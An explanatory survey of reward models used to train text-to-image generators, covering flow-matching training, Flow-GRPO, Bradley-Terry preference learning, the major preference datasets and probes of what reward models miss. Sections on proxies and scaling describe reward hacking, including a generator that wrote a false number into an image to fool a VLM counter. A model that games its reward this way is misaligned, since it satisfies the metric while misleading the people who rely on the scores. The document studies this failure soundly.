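# Reward models for text-to-image generation: human preference, composition and legible text

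## What a reward for image generation is and how training uses it

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces an image from a written prompt. A reward model takes a prompt and an image and returns a single number, which should be higher when the image is better. Developers use that number to pick the best of several finished images or to train the generator further, so that high-scoring images become more likely. Much of this work targets human preference, composition and legible text. Human preference means which of two images people would rather have. Composition means that the requested objects, counts, colours, attributes and positions are all correct in the same image. Legible text means that the words on a sign or poster, for example, match those in the prompt.

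### From noise to an image

Most current image generators are diffusion models or flow-matching models. Both begin with an array of random numbers and turn it into an image through a series of small denoising steps. To train a flow-matching model, developers take a real image $x_0$ and blend it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$$

At $t=0$ the blend is the clean image and at $t=1$ it is pure noise. The network receives the blend, the value of $t$ and the caption, and predicts the velocity $\epsilon - x_0$, which points from the image towards the noise. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise, then repeatedly computes the velocity and moves a short distance against it. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available model with 2.5 billion parameters that is used in many of this field's experiments, takes 40 such steps by default. Diffusion models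 differ from flow-matching models mainly in the schedule for adding noise, and *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) treats the two families as formulations of one process. In practice the steps operate on a compressed version of the image, the latent, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

This first stage of training minimises the average error of the network's predictions over a very large collection of captioned images. For diffusion models the loss approximates the likelihood of the training data, so it pushes the generator to reproduce the kinds of picture in the collection, which is not quite what users want. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) point out in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* that changing the loss to follow likelihood more strictly often makes the images look worse. Xu,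 Liu and colleagues (2023) observe in *ImageReward* that the training images are noisy and that their captions differ from the prompts people write. The loss also has no term for the number of objects or the spelling of a word, and a picture of three giraffes is a likely picture even if the prompt asked for four.

GenEval measures this shortfall by using an object detector to check images generated from templated prompts, such as "a photo of four giraffes". *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, before any reward training, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 50% for counting and 24% for relative position on GenEval, and wrote requested text with 59% accuracy. Larger and newer models do better, but Khan, Yu and colleagues (November 2026), in *Dense Latent Reward Alignment for Text-to-Image Flow Matching Models*, still described state-of-the-art generators as consistently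 struggling with counts, attributes and spatial arrangement.

### Learned and rule-based rewards

The reward for a finished image $x_0$ made from prompt $c$ is $r(x_0, c)$. A learned reward comes from a neural network fitted to human judgements. Xu and colleagues trained ImageReward, an early example, on about 137,000 comparisons in which annotators had ranked images made from the same prompt. A rule-based reward applies a fixed formula to the output of a measuring tool. For composition, the tool can be an object detector, and the formula can compare the detected objects with the requested ones. For text, a recognition program transcribes the lettering in the image, and the formula counts the characters that differ from the target.

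Only the last step of a "rule-based" reward is a rule, since the detector and the recognition program are trained networks that make errors. Some rewards fall between the two kinds. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes in images and text and answers in text, can describe an image or answer questions about it, and a simple rule can then turn its answers into a score.

The two kinds of reward provide different information for training. A neural network is differentiable, so it provides both a score and a gradient, which shows how each pixel would have to change to raise the score. A count of detected objects jumps from three to four with no useful gradient in between, so training on it can use only the score.

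### Selecting images and following gradients

The simplest way to use a reward is to leave the generator unchanged, sample $n$ images for a prompt, score them and keep the best. Xu and colleagues did this with 64 images per prompt and obtained visibly better pictures, but they considered the method too computationally demanding for practical use, since each delivered image requires 64 generations. Scoring half-finished images reduces the computation. Khan and colleagues trained a scorer that ranks noisy latents partway through denoising, so that the sampler completes only the most promising candidate.

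A more basic limit is that selection works only if the generator already produces high-scoring images often enough (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models*). If each sample is right with probability $p$, and the reward never errs, the chance that at least one of $n$ samples is right is $1-(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.24$, eight samples give a chance of about 89%. With $p = 0.001$, even 64 samples give only about 6%, so for such prompts the generator itself has to change.

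If the reward is differentiable, the most direct way to train the generator is to send the reward's gradient back through the denoising steps to the generator's parameters. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) notes that a human preference is not differentiable but that a neural stand-in for it, such as ImageReward, is. Xu and colleagues introduced an algorithm of this type, ReFL (Reward Feedback Learning), along with ImageReward. At each of 40 denoising steps, they predicted the final image directly from the partly denoised one and scored the prediction. All the scores were low up to about step 15, and they separated good generations from bad ones only after step 30. ReFL therefore runs the sampler without gradients to a randomly chosen step between 30 and 40, predicts the finished image from there, scores it, and backpropagates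 through that single step. Always using the last step made training unstable. ReFL also keeps some of the original training loss to slow overfitting.

*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (Clark, Vicol and colleagues, 2023) goes further with DRaFT (Direct Reward Fine-Tuning), which backpropagates through the full sampling procedure. Variants that take less computation backpropagate through only part of it; one of them, DRaFT-LV, uses only the final step and averages the gradient over several draws of noise. These methods need few samples, but Wang and colleagues describe two obstacles to running them over a whole trajectory. Storing the network's activations for every step is infeasible for large models, and the gradient is multiplied by another matrix at each step, so it can grow out of control by the time it reaches the early steps. Their own method, FlowBP,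 differentiates only a small chosen set of steps and lets the gradient pass through at most one of these matrices. None of these methods can directly use a reward that has no gradient, such as a detector's count.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning needs only the score, so the reward can be a black box. It raises the probability of outputs that scored well and lowers the probability of outputs that scored badly. With diffusion models, the probability of a whole image is hard to compute. Black and colleagues' 2023 method, denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO), avoids this problem by treating each denoising step as a separate decision. The state is the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the next, slightly cleaner image. The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it equals $r(x_0, c)$.

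The gain is that a single step of a diffusion sampler is a draw from a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and variance, and its probability is easy to compute exactly. The gradient of the expected reward is then

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t, c)\; r(x_0,c)\Big]$$

where $\theta$ stands for the generator's parameters. In words, every step on the way to an image becomes more likely in proportion to the reward that the image eventually earned. Black and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with rewards for file size and for a learned aesthetic score. For the same number of reward evaluations it beat reward-weighted regression, a simpler method that repeats ordinary training on the model's own images and gives the high-scoring ones more weight. They also rewarded agreement with prompts about animals doing human things. The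 original model had never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", so that prompt on its own would have supplied no signal at all. It improved because the model was learning from easier prompts at the same time.

### Flow-GRPO step by step

In 2025 Liu and colleagues applied the idea to flow-matching models. Their algorithm, Flow-GRPO, adapts group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method used to train language models, and has become the usual baseline in this field.

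A flow-matching model normally generates images deterministically, so the starting noise determines every later step. This is efficient but makes reinforcement learning difficult. Each noisy image has exactly one successor, so there is no convenient step probability to raise or lower, and the model explores only by varying the starting noise. Liu and colleagues therefore made the sampler random. At each step, their sampler adds fresh Gaussian noise and adjusts the movement to compensate, so the overall distribution of images at each noise level is the same as with the deterministic sampler. With 40 steps, images from the two samplers look equally good. The amount of noise needs tuning because too little slows learning, while far too much ruins the images, so every reward is zero and training fails.

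In each round of training, the current generator starts by sampling a group of $G$ images for a prompt. Liu and colleagues used 24 images per prompt and made each in 10 denoising steps instead of the usual 40. Images made in 10 random steps have blurred details and drifting colours, but they are good enough for training because the algorithm only compares images within a group. Using fewer steps made training more than four times faster with no loss of final reward, and the finished model still uses 40 steps.

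The reward function scores every image, and the algorithm converts the scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$ into group advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the group's scores and $s$ is their standard deviation.

Suppose the prompt is "a photo of four giraffes" and the group has only four images. An image's reward is 1 if it shows four giraffes, and falls by 0.25 for each one missing.

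| Image | Giraffes | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.00 | 0.375 | 1.34 |
| B | 3 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.45 |
| C | 2 | 0.50 | −0.125 | −0.45 |
| D | 1 | 0.25 | −0.375 | −1.34 |

The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.28. Image B is wrong, but its advantage is positive because its reward is above the group's mean. If the other three images had all shown four giraffes, image B would have had a negative advantage. If all four images had received the same reward, every numerator would be zero and the prompt would provide no training signal. Dividing by the standard deviation also means that a group whose scores differ by thousandths gets advantages as large as those in the table.

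Next comes the update. For each step of each image, the algorithm computes the ratio between the step's probability under the parameters being trained and its probability under the parameters that generated the image:

$$\rho_t^i = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}^i \mid x_t^i, c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-1}^i \mid x_t^i, c)}$$

It then maximises the average, over all images and steps, of

$$\min\big(\rho_t^i A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t^i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}})$$

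The first part makes the steps that led to image A more likely and the steps that led to image D less likely. Clipping limits how much one batch of images can change the model. Once the ratio for a step of image A passes $1+\varepsilon$, raising it further adds nothing to the objective, and neither does lowering the ratio for a step of image D below $1-\varepsilon$. The permitted range can be very narrow. Black and colleagues, who also clipped the ratio, set $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001, so making a step more likely added nothing to the objective beyond an increase of 0.01%.

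The second part is the KL penalty, which increases as the generator's output distribution moves away from that of the reference model, the frozen generator from which training started. In Flow-GRPO the penalty takes little compute, because at each step it is proportional to the squared difference between the velocities that the two models predict. The coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight, and Liu and colleagues used 0.04 for composition and text and 0.01 for preference.

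Leaving the details of the algorithm aside, training of this kind seeks the generator that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_0,c)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x_0\mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\big)$$

This problem has a known exact solution, which *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Direct Group Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out:

$$p^*(x_0\mid c) \;\propto\; p_{\text{ref}}(x_0\mid c)\, \exp\big(r(x_0,c)/\beta\big)$$

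The ideal result is thus the original generator with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If one image scores 1 point more than another and $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds between them shift by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, in favour of the higher-scoring one. Halving $\beta$ squares that factor. When $\beta$ is small, the reward almost entirely determines which images are likely, and what the original model learned about how pictures look has little effect.

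Later work has tried to fix two weaknesses in Flow-GRPO. The first is that all the steps behind an image share one advantage, so the optimiser has no information about whether image D lost its giraffes early, when the layout formed, or late. Khan and colleagues replaced the single final reward with scores on intermediate latents. Their method trained in about a tenth of the time, nearly matched Flow-GRPO on one composition benchmark (59.37 against 59.44) and fell somewhat short on another (21.44 against 23.40). The second weakness is the random sampler. DiffusionNFT, by Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), removes it by returning to the ordinary flow-matching loss and using the rewards to steer the model towards its better images and away from its worse ones. In head-to-head comparisons it was 3 to 25 times faster than Flow-GRPO.

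### Why every reward is a proxy

Developers would like to maximise a person's judgement of the image. Xu and colleagues call human evaluation the touchstone but note that it takes too much labour to scale up. Training therefore optimises a proxy reward, a score that stands in for that judgement. A preference reward is a network's estimate of what its annotators would have chosen. A composition reward depends on the output of a detector or a VLM, and a text reward depends on a recognition program's transcription. Each proxy agrees with people on many ordinary images but disagrees with them in some cases.

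An optimiser will exploit an error in the reward function as readily as it will make a real improvement, because either raises the score. Black and colleagues saw this when they trained a generator on prompts that specified a number of animals, with a VLM supplying the reward. The generator began to write the number into the picture. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas", and the VLM treated the text as evidence that there were six.

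Over-optimisation, which many papers call reward hacking, occurs when training keeps raising the proxy reward while the real quality or variety of the images falls. Researchers cannot detect this from the reward alone, so they also track held-out metrics, which are scores that the training does not optimise. Liu and colleagues used four, covering aesthetics, visible distortion and general preference, on a separate set of varied prompts. Training for composition or text lowered these scores when there was no KL penalty, but they mostly held up or improved when the penalty was used.

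## Learning a score from human choices between images

A preference reward is learned from choices people make between two images generated from the same prompt. Developers train a network on several hundred thousand of these choices, or more recently several million, to give each image a score. The difference between two scores predicts which image people would pick. The scores depend on what the voters saw and what instructions they followed, so the way developers collect the choices matters as much as the network.

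### Who votes, and on what

The ImageReward data came from hired annotators. Xu and colleagues used an algorithm that favours variety to select 10,000 prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that people had typed into Stable Diffusion. Each prompt came with four to nine images. Applicants for the annotation work took a test, and the researchers turned away those who disagreed too often with them and with the other annotators. Inspectors then double-checked every annotation and reassigned invalid ones.

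For ImageReward, annotators first rated each image for its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its overall quality. Fidelity covered realism, looks and errors such as a Spider-Man with more than two legs. The annotators also flagged harmful content, then sorted the images into five slots from best to worst. A ranking of $k$ images yields up to $k(k-1)/2$ pairs, so 8,878 usable prompts yielded roughly 137,000 comparisons. When the criteria conflicted, the guidelines for most tasks put fidelity and harmlessness above the match to the prompt, unless one image matched clearly better and was only slightly worse in other ways. An ImageReward score therefore combines all three criteria and gives the match to the prompt the least weight.

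For *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected choices from people who wanted the images for themselves. In their web app, a user types a prompt, sees two images and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again. In a pilot, this format produced more engagement and agreement than showing four images or forbidding ties. The team required a Gmail or Discord login, capped the number of votes per user, and banned people who voted implausibly fast or ran several copies of the app. The training set for their reward model, PickScore, holds 583,747 choices by 4,375 users. The app set no criteria for choosing, so a vote reflects whatever the user had in mind, including preferences not stated in the prompt.

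In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) described problems with the prompts in DiffusionDB and Pick-a-Pic. About 15% of DiffusionDB prompts name one artist, Greg Rutkowski, and some ask for contradictory styles, such as a hyper-realistic Renaissance oil painting. In Pick-a-Pic, about 35% of the choices are for prompts that appear more than 50 times. For the HPSv2 reward model, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite DiffusionDB prompts as single plain sentences and added captions of real photographs. They hired 57 people without special training in art, 50 to label and 7 to check the labels, and collected 798,090 choices.

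The annotators' guidelines rank a clearly more attractive and better rendered image first even if the other one matches the prompt better. The prompt decides only when the two are about equally appealing. In one example, the prompt asks for a cat with two horns, and a clean picture in which the horns came out as elf ears ranks above a blurry, malformed one. HPSv2 learned from labels made under this rule, so its low weight on the prompt partly reflects the annotators' instructions.

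*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) widened the range of images compared. Its 1.17 million comparisons cover 16 generators, nearly 58,000 high-quality photographs and the picks of users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator. To qualify, annotators had to match the answers of a panel of professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Between 9 and 19 people then judged each pair on aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence, with no fixed rule for weighing these criteria. Apart from the Midjourney picks, training used only pairs on which the annotators agreed with more than 95% confidence. This filter removes careless votes, but also honest disagreement. If people split 60–40 on a pair, the pair is dropped, and training provides no direct evidence that the two images are nearly equal.

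The largest collection so far comes from Arena, a public platform where people compare images from unnamed generators and vote for the better one. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, used about 5 million votes cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on images from more than 100 generators. They filtered out careless voters and low-quality prompts before training. Voters gave an overall preference, and Ban and colleagues describe the resulting score as holistic. It covers visual quality, layout and aesthetics, but does not explicitly measure whether the image follows the prompt.

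Qian, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *DyCoRM*, tried to separate the criteria that an overall vote combines. Their annotators first wrote down about five criteria that mattered for a particular prompt and pair of images, such as readable text for a poster or facial expression for a story illustration. They then compared the images on each criterion and finally overall. On the resulting benchmark, ImageReward matched 67% of the overall choices but only 50% of the choices under a single criterion. PickScore fell from 66% to 49%. Some loss was inevitable because neither model has an input for the criterion, but the drop still suggests that an overall score carries little information about any one property of an image.

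### From choices to a score

Nearly all of these reward models rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a rule from the 1950s for turning the results of paired comparisons into scores. If the network gives images $x_1$ and $x_2$ the scores $r(x_1,c)$ and $r(x_2,c)$ for prompt $c$, the predicted chance that a person picks $x_1$ is

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_1,c)-r(x_2,c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

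Suppose the first image scores 2.3 and the second 1.3. The gap is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so people should choose the first image about 73% of the time. That figure would be 50% for a gap of 0, 88% for a gap of 2, and 95% for a gap of 3.

Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which a person preferred $x_w$ to $x_l$, the loss is

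$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c)\big)$$

In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the voter picked the first image and 1.31 if the voter picked the second. Each vote pushes on the gap with a strength equal to one minus the probability the network gave that vote. A vote for the first image, the likelier choice, widens the gap with strength 0.27, and a vote for the second narrows it with strength 0.73. If 73 of 100 people pick the first image, the combined pushes in the two directions cancel at a gap of about 1. With enough votes, the gap settles at the logarithm of the odds that a voter picks the first image.

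PickScore and HPSv2 exponentiate both images' scores and divide each result by the sum. For two images, this gives the same probability as applying the logistic function to the difference between the scores. For ties, Kirstain and colleagues set the target at 0.5 for each image, so the loss is lowest when the scores are equal. They also gave less weight to choices on frequently repeated prompts, to keep a few popular prompts from dominating.

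The loss depends only on the difference between two images' scores, and voters compared only images made from the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every image from one prompt therefore changes none of the predictions, and the data do not determine whether a castle that scores 2 is better than a portrait that scores 1. Group advantages avoid this problem because they subtract the mean for each prompt. Reward models also use different scales. The average scores of different generators ran from −1.2 to 0.3 on ImageReward in one test and from −0.2 to 10.6 on HPSv3 in another, so a KL coefficient tuned for one reward will not suit the other.

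The rule also assumes that one scale can describe everybody. If the first image beats the second 73% of the time and the second beats a third 73% of the time, the rule implies that the first beats the third 88% of the time. Votes from people who care about different things may not follow this pattern. If half the voters always choose a watercolour and the other half always choose a photograph, the fitted gap between the two scores is zero, the same as if nobody had a preference. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) groups the votes in Pick-a-Pic by user identifier and fits personal rewards for the 631 users with the most comparisons.

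HPSv3 changes the rule to allow for unreliable labels. Its network outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each image's score, and the predicted win rate is an average over the possible scores. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the predicted win rate is about 68%, compared with 73% if both standard deviations were zero. The network can therefore predict a win rate closer to 50% for a difficult pair without moving the means closer together.

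### From CLIP to vision-language models

PickScore and HPSv2 are both fine-tuned versions of CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder outputs a list of numbers, a vector, and pretraining on captioned images makes the vectors of a matching image and text point in similar directions. The score is the product of the two vectors multiplied by a constant:

$$r(x,c) = T\; E_{\text{text}}(c)\cdot E_{\text{image}}(x)$$

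This takes very little compute. Kirstain and colleagues trained PickScore in less than an hour on eight GPUs. But the model compares the text and the image only in the final inner product, after the encoder has compressed the whole picture into a single vector. HPSv2 also shrinks the picture to 224 by 224 pixels before encoding it.

ImageReward uses BLIP, another model pretrained on images and captions. It combines text and image features through cross-attention, which relates individual words to individual parts of the picture. A small network then turns the combined features into a score. With the same training data, BLIP predicted 65.1% of human choices, compared with 63.0% for CLIP. BLIP overfitted quickly, so Xu and colleagues had to freeze some of its layers.

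HPSv3 replaced these encoders with Qwen2-VL, a VLM with 7 billion parameters, and put a small scoring network on top. To isolate the effect of this change, Ma and colleagues trained a CLIP-based version in the same way. It reached 63.5% accuracy on the HPSv3 test set, compared with 66.3% for a 2-billion-parameter VLM and 76.9% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The smaller VLM did worse than CLIP on the three older test sets, so using a VLM does not by itself explain the gain. Allowing for unreliable labels raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points on the HPSv3 test set and 2.2 on the Pick-a-Pic test set.

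The Arena reward model continues in this direction with Qwen3.6-27B, a VLM with 27 billion parameters. Its input is the prompt, then the image, then a special marker. A single linear layer turns the network's internal state at that marker into a Bradley-Terry score. During training, Ban and colleagues slightly varied each image's brightness, contrast, saturation and hue and added faint noise, so that the score would depend less on such superficial properties.

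Ma and colleagues compiled the following accuracies, which are the percentages of human choices that each model predicts correctly. Each column shows results on the test set of one of the four datasets.

| Model | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPSv2 | HPSv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without preference training | 57.1 | 60.8 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
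| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |

HPSv3 has the highest score in every column, though its training data include an extended version of the HPSv2 dataset. The older models are much less reliable on datasets other than their own. PickScore predicts the human choice for 80% of the HPSv2 pairs but only 62% of the ImageReward pairs.

Comparing numbers across columns is misleading, because the pairs differ in difficulty. Two ImageReward annotators agreed with each other only 65% of the time, so a model that scores 65% there is about as good a predictor as another annotator. For HPSv2, two people agreed on 78% of pairs on average. They agreed 93% of the time when an image from Stable Diffusion 2.0 was compared with one from GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65% of the time when it was compared with one from Stable Diffusion 1.4. HPSv2 itself predicted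 99% of the choices in the first comparison and 72% in the second. Reinforcement learning compares images that one generator made from one prompt, which is much more like the second comparison than the first. The overall accuracy therefore probably overstates how well these reward models rank the images in a training group.

Kirstain and colleagues called PickScore "superhuman" because it predicted 70.5% of users' choices, while human experts predicted 68.0%. The experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who did not know what the original users had wanted. The test set held 500 pairs, so the 2.5-point difference could easily be due to chance. PickScore is best regarded as equal to an outsider at guessing users' choices. The researchers also noticed that, compared with plain CLIP, PickScore often gave the higher score to the prettier image, sometimes at the expense of faithfulness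 to the prompt.

### Asking a question instead of adding a score

A VLM's pretraining teaches it to predict the next word, and a Bradley-Terry head discards that ability in favour of a new output. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RewardDance*, a project at ByteDance, kept the original output. Their reward model receives the prompt, two images and an instruction that lists what to look for, including correct objects, accurate text and consistent style. It then has to answer whether the second image is better than the first. The reward is the probability that the model assigns to the word "yes":

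$$r = P(\text{"yes"} \mid x_1, x_2, c, \text{instruction})$$

Here $x_2$ is the image to be scored and $x_1$ is a reference image. Before training, the team generates up to 16 images per prompt, compares them in pairs with the same reward model, and keeps those with the most wins as references. Because the reward is a probability, it has a gradient, and the team trains the generator with ReFL.

The researchers also trained the reward model to explain its answers, using explanations written by a larger VLM. The explanation can come before or after the answer. They train the generator with the version that answers first, so the reward is available after a single word.

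Human evaluators checked how many of the requested elements appeared in images from a 240-prompt benchmark. ByteDance's own generator, Seedream 3.0, scored 80.7 after training with an 8-billion-parameter reward model that had an ordinary regression head. Using the model's probability of "yes" for a single image as the reward instead gave 81.0, adding a reference image gave 81.6, and then training on explanations gave 83.6. The first two gains are weak evidence on 240 prompts, although the same steps also helped FLUX.1-dev, an open model, whose score rose from 70.8 to 71.6 and then to 73.0. The quality of the references mattered more. Seedream scored 83.6 with the two best of 16 images as references, but 80.6 with the two worst. A plausible reason is that a probability cannot exceed 1, so an image that almost certainly beats a poor reference already scores close to the maximum, and improving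 it further hardly changes the reward.

DyCoRM provides separate evidence for judging two images together. Qian and colleagues trained one version that scored each image separately and another that looked at both, and the second was consistently more accurate. In reinforcement learning, however, ranking a group of 24 images by comparing every pair takes 276 judgements, while scoring them one at a time takes 24. Comparing each image with a fixed reference image instead brings the number back to 24.

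Other reward models generate their judgments as text. In *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a VLM, UnifiedReward, on about 236,000 examples to produce either a sentence stating which of two images is better or a rating of a single image. UnifiedReward also covers video and judges answers to questions about images and video. It learns by ordinary next-word training on the text of the judgment, without the Bradley-Terry loss. The researchers kept each source dataset's rating scale, so the instruction has to specify which scale applies. Some examples also record whether each element of the prompt is present, which an overall vote does not.

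Wang and colleagues used UnifiedReward's judgements to prepare training data. They generated several images per prompt, split them into pairs and used UnifiedReward to choose the better image in each pair. They then used it to rate every image individually, and kept the highest-rated winner and the lowest-rated loser. They trained the generator on these pairs with direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred image more likely relative to the rejected one and needs no reward score during training.

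Later models generate more text before choosing between images. According to *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), UnifiedReward-Think sets out its reasoning but relies on fixed criteria, while UnifiedReward-Flex adapts its assessment to the context but doesn't give the criteria explicit weights. The RubricRM model generates a set of criteria for each prompt, with weights that add up to 1, and then scores both images from 0 to 4 on each criterion. For example, if the weights are 0.5 for the number of objects, 0.3 for style and 0.2 for sharpness, an image with scores of 4, 2 and 2 totals 3.0 and beats an image with scores of 1, 4 and 4, which totals 2.5. A developer can see from these scores that the number of objects decided the result, which a Bradley-Terry score would not show.

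Human voters chose between the images but did not explain their choices. Kan and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro both images and the human verdict, asked it to write a scoring scheme and scores, and discarded the result if the totals contradicted the verdict. RubricRM therefore learned from explanations that Gemini wrote to fit a known answer, and the voters may have had different reasons. Written scores are also coarse, which makes ties within a group more likely.

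### Larger reward models and more votes

Wu and colleagues trained RewardDance models with 1 to 26 billion parameters and used each to train the same two generators. The accuracy column below shows each model's accuracy on more than 4,000 pairs from older public datasets, which differ from RewardDance's training data. The other columns show human evaluators' scores for how well the images matched the prompts.

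| Reward model | Accuracy on unfamiliar pairs (%) | FLUX.1-dev | Seedream 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.0 | 74.1 |
| 1 billion | 69.1 | 70.7 | 74.9 |
| 2 billion | 69.6 | 72.4 | 75.3 |
| 4 billion | 71.9 | 72.2 | 79.5 |
| 8 billion | 71.9 | 73.0 | 81.6 |
| 26 billion | 80.9 | 73.6 | 84.8 |

Larger reward models improved the generators more, especially Seedream. With FLUX.1-dev, the smallest reward model gave more than half of the total gain. A reward model's accuracy on familiar pairs was a poor guide to how well it would train a generator. The 4-billion-parameter model was less accurate on these pairs than the 2-billion-parameter model (65.4% against 69.4%), but it trained Seedream much better.

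Wu and colleagues also claim that large reward models resist over-optimisation, based on how widely the rewards varied during training. With the 1-billion and 2-billion models, the rewards soon converged to a narrow band, which they interpret as a sign that the generator was producing uniform, high-scoring images. With the 26-billion model, the rewards still varied widely late in training. This evidence is indirect. A wide spread is consistent with a generator that is still producing varied images, but it could also appear if the larger model separated similar images more sharply or if training had further to go. Human scores show that the match to the prompt kept improving with reward model size, but they do not measure variety or beauty, and the researchers leave aesthetics to future work.

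A more basic objection is that making a reward model larger does not add unfamiliar images to its training data. Even the 26-billion-parameter model disagreed with people on 19% of the unfamiliar pairs. Some of that disagreement is noise in the human labels. But those pairs were ordinary outputs of existing generators, whereas training against a reward pushes a generator towards images that no annotator has judged, where the reward model has to extrapolate.

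The slightly larger Arena reward model supports the objection. When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev, an open generator with 32 billion parameters, on this reward alone, the reward kept rising while image quality soon levelled off and then declined. Even the best checkpoint was preferred to the original model only 50.7% of the time. This shows that 27 billion parameters and 5 million votes are not enough by themselves to prevent such a decline. It is not a direct refutation, because the Arena model uses a Bradley-Terry head and Wu and colleagues attribute part of the resistance to the "yes" format. In their own comparison of two 2-billion-parameter models, rewards from the "yes" format stayed more varied than those from a regression head.

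Ban and colleagues also measured how much additional votes helped. They saved copies of the Arena reward model at four points in its training and used each copy to train FLUX.2-dev, alongside the same two checklist rewards each time. Gemini 3.5 Flash, a VLM, then compared the results with the original generator on 1,000 prompts. The win rate was 0.537 with a reward model trained on about 10,000 preference pairs, 0.607 with 100,000, 0.611 with 500,000 and 0.642 with the full set.

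More data helped overall, but unevenly. The first tenfold increase in pairs added 7 points, the next fivefold increase added 0.4, and the last elevenfold increase added 3. With 1,000 prompts, chance alone can shift a win rate by a point or two, and each result comes from a single training run, so the 0.4-point difference is too small to distinguish from chance. The first result may also understate what a reward model can learn from 10,000 pairs. The model processed about 1,000 pairs per update, so the earliest copy had received only about ten updates, and several passes over the same pairs might have improved it.

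PickScore is far smaller than the Arena model and learned from older images. With Gemini as the VLM judge, a generator trained with PickScore in the same recipe had a win rate of 0.581, lower than with the Arena copy trained on 100,000 pairs. The order reversed when GPT-5.4 was the judge. The generator trained with PickScore then won 61.1% of its comparisons with the original generator, while the one trained with the full Arena model won 56.1%.

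## What preference scores miss in an image

Researchers usually test a preference reward model by the share of human choices it predicts, but this share does not show what the predictions are based on. For example, if a prompt asks for a cup to the left of a plate and people pick the image that gets this right, a reward model may score that image higher because of the objects' positions or only because the image is sharper. Several groups have therefore tested trained reward models by making controlled changes to the prompt or the image and recording how the score changes.

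### One image, two captions

Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, gave each reward model one image and two captions, only one of them true, and counted how often the true caption scored higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Both captions are scored against the same image, so its style and sharpness cannot decide the result.

The researchers converted eight existing tests of visual understanding to this format. Winoground pairs captions that arrange the same things differently, such as "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog". SugarCrepe has three parts, which add, replace or swap objects and attributes in a true caption. WhatsUp covers positions, CV-Bench has one set for spatial relations and one for counting, and CountBench covers counting up to ten. The table gives accuracies in per cent for five of the eight,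 and its last column gives the mean of all eight.

| Model | Human choices (ImageReward test set) | Winoground | SugarCrepe, swaps | WhatsUp | CV-Bench, relations | CV-Bench, counting | Mean of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.1 | 56.8 | 83.9 | 52.0 | 51.8 | 55.6 | 68.5 |
| PickScore | 61.6 | 54.6 | 64.9 | 50.6 | 51.7 | 52.8 | 63.8 |
| HPSv2 | 65.7 | 54.2 | 67.0 | 50.0 | 48.9 | 56.2 | 66.3 |
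| HPSv3 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 72.1 | 85.9 | 79.1 | 62.7 | 76.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 56.6 | 83.4 | 95.7 | 97.0 | 89.2 | 70.5 | 89.4 |

The three older reward models are close to chance on positions, relations and counting in CV-Bench, and only a little better on Winoground. They are much better at rejecting captions that mention something not in the picture, and ImageReward rejected 96% of these. HPSv3 is far better at positions but rejected only 80% of those captions. It also trails ImageReward on all three parts of SugarCrepe, despite having a larger network and roughly nine times as many training comparisons.

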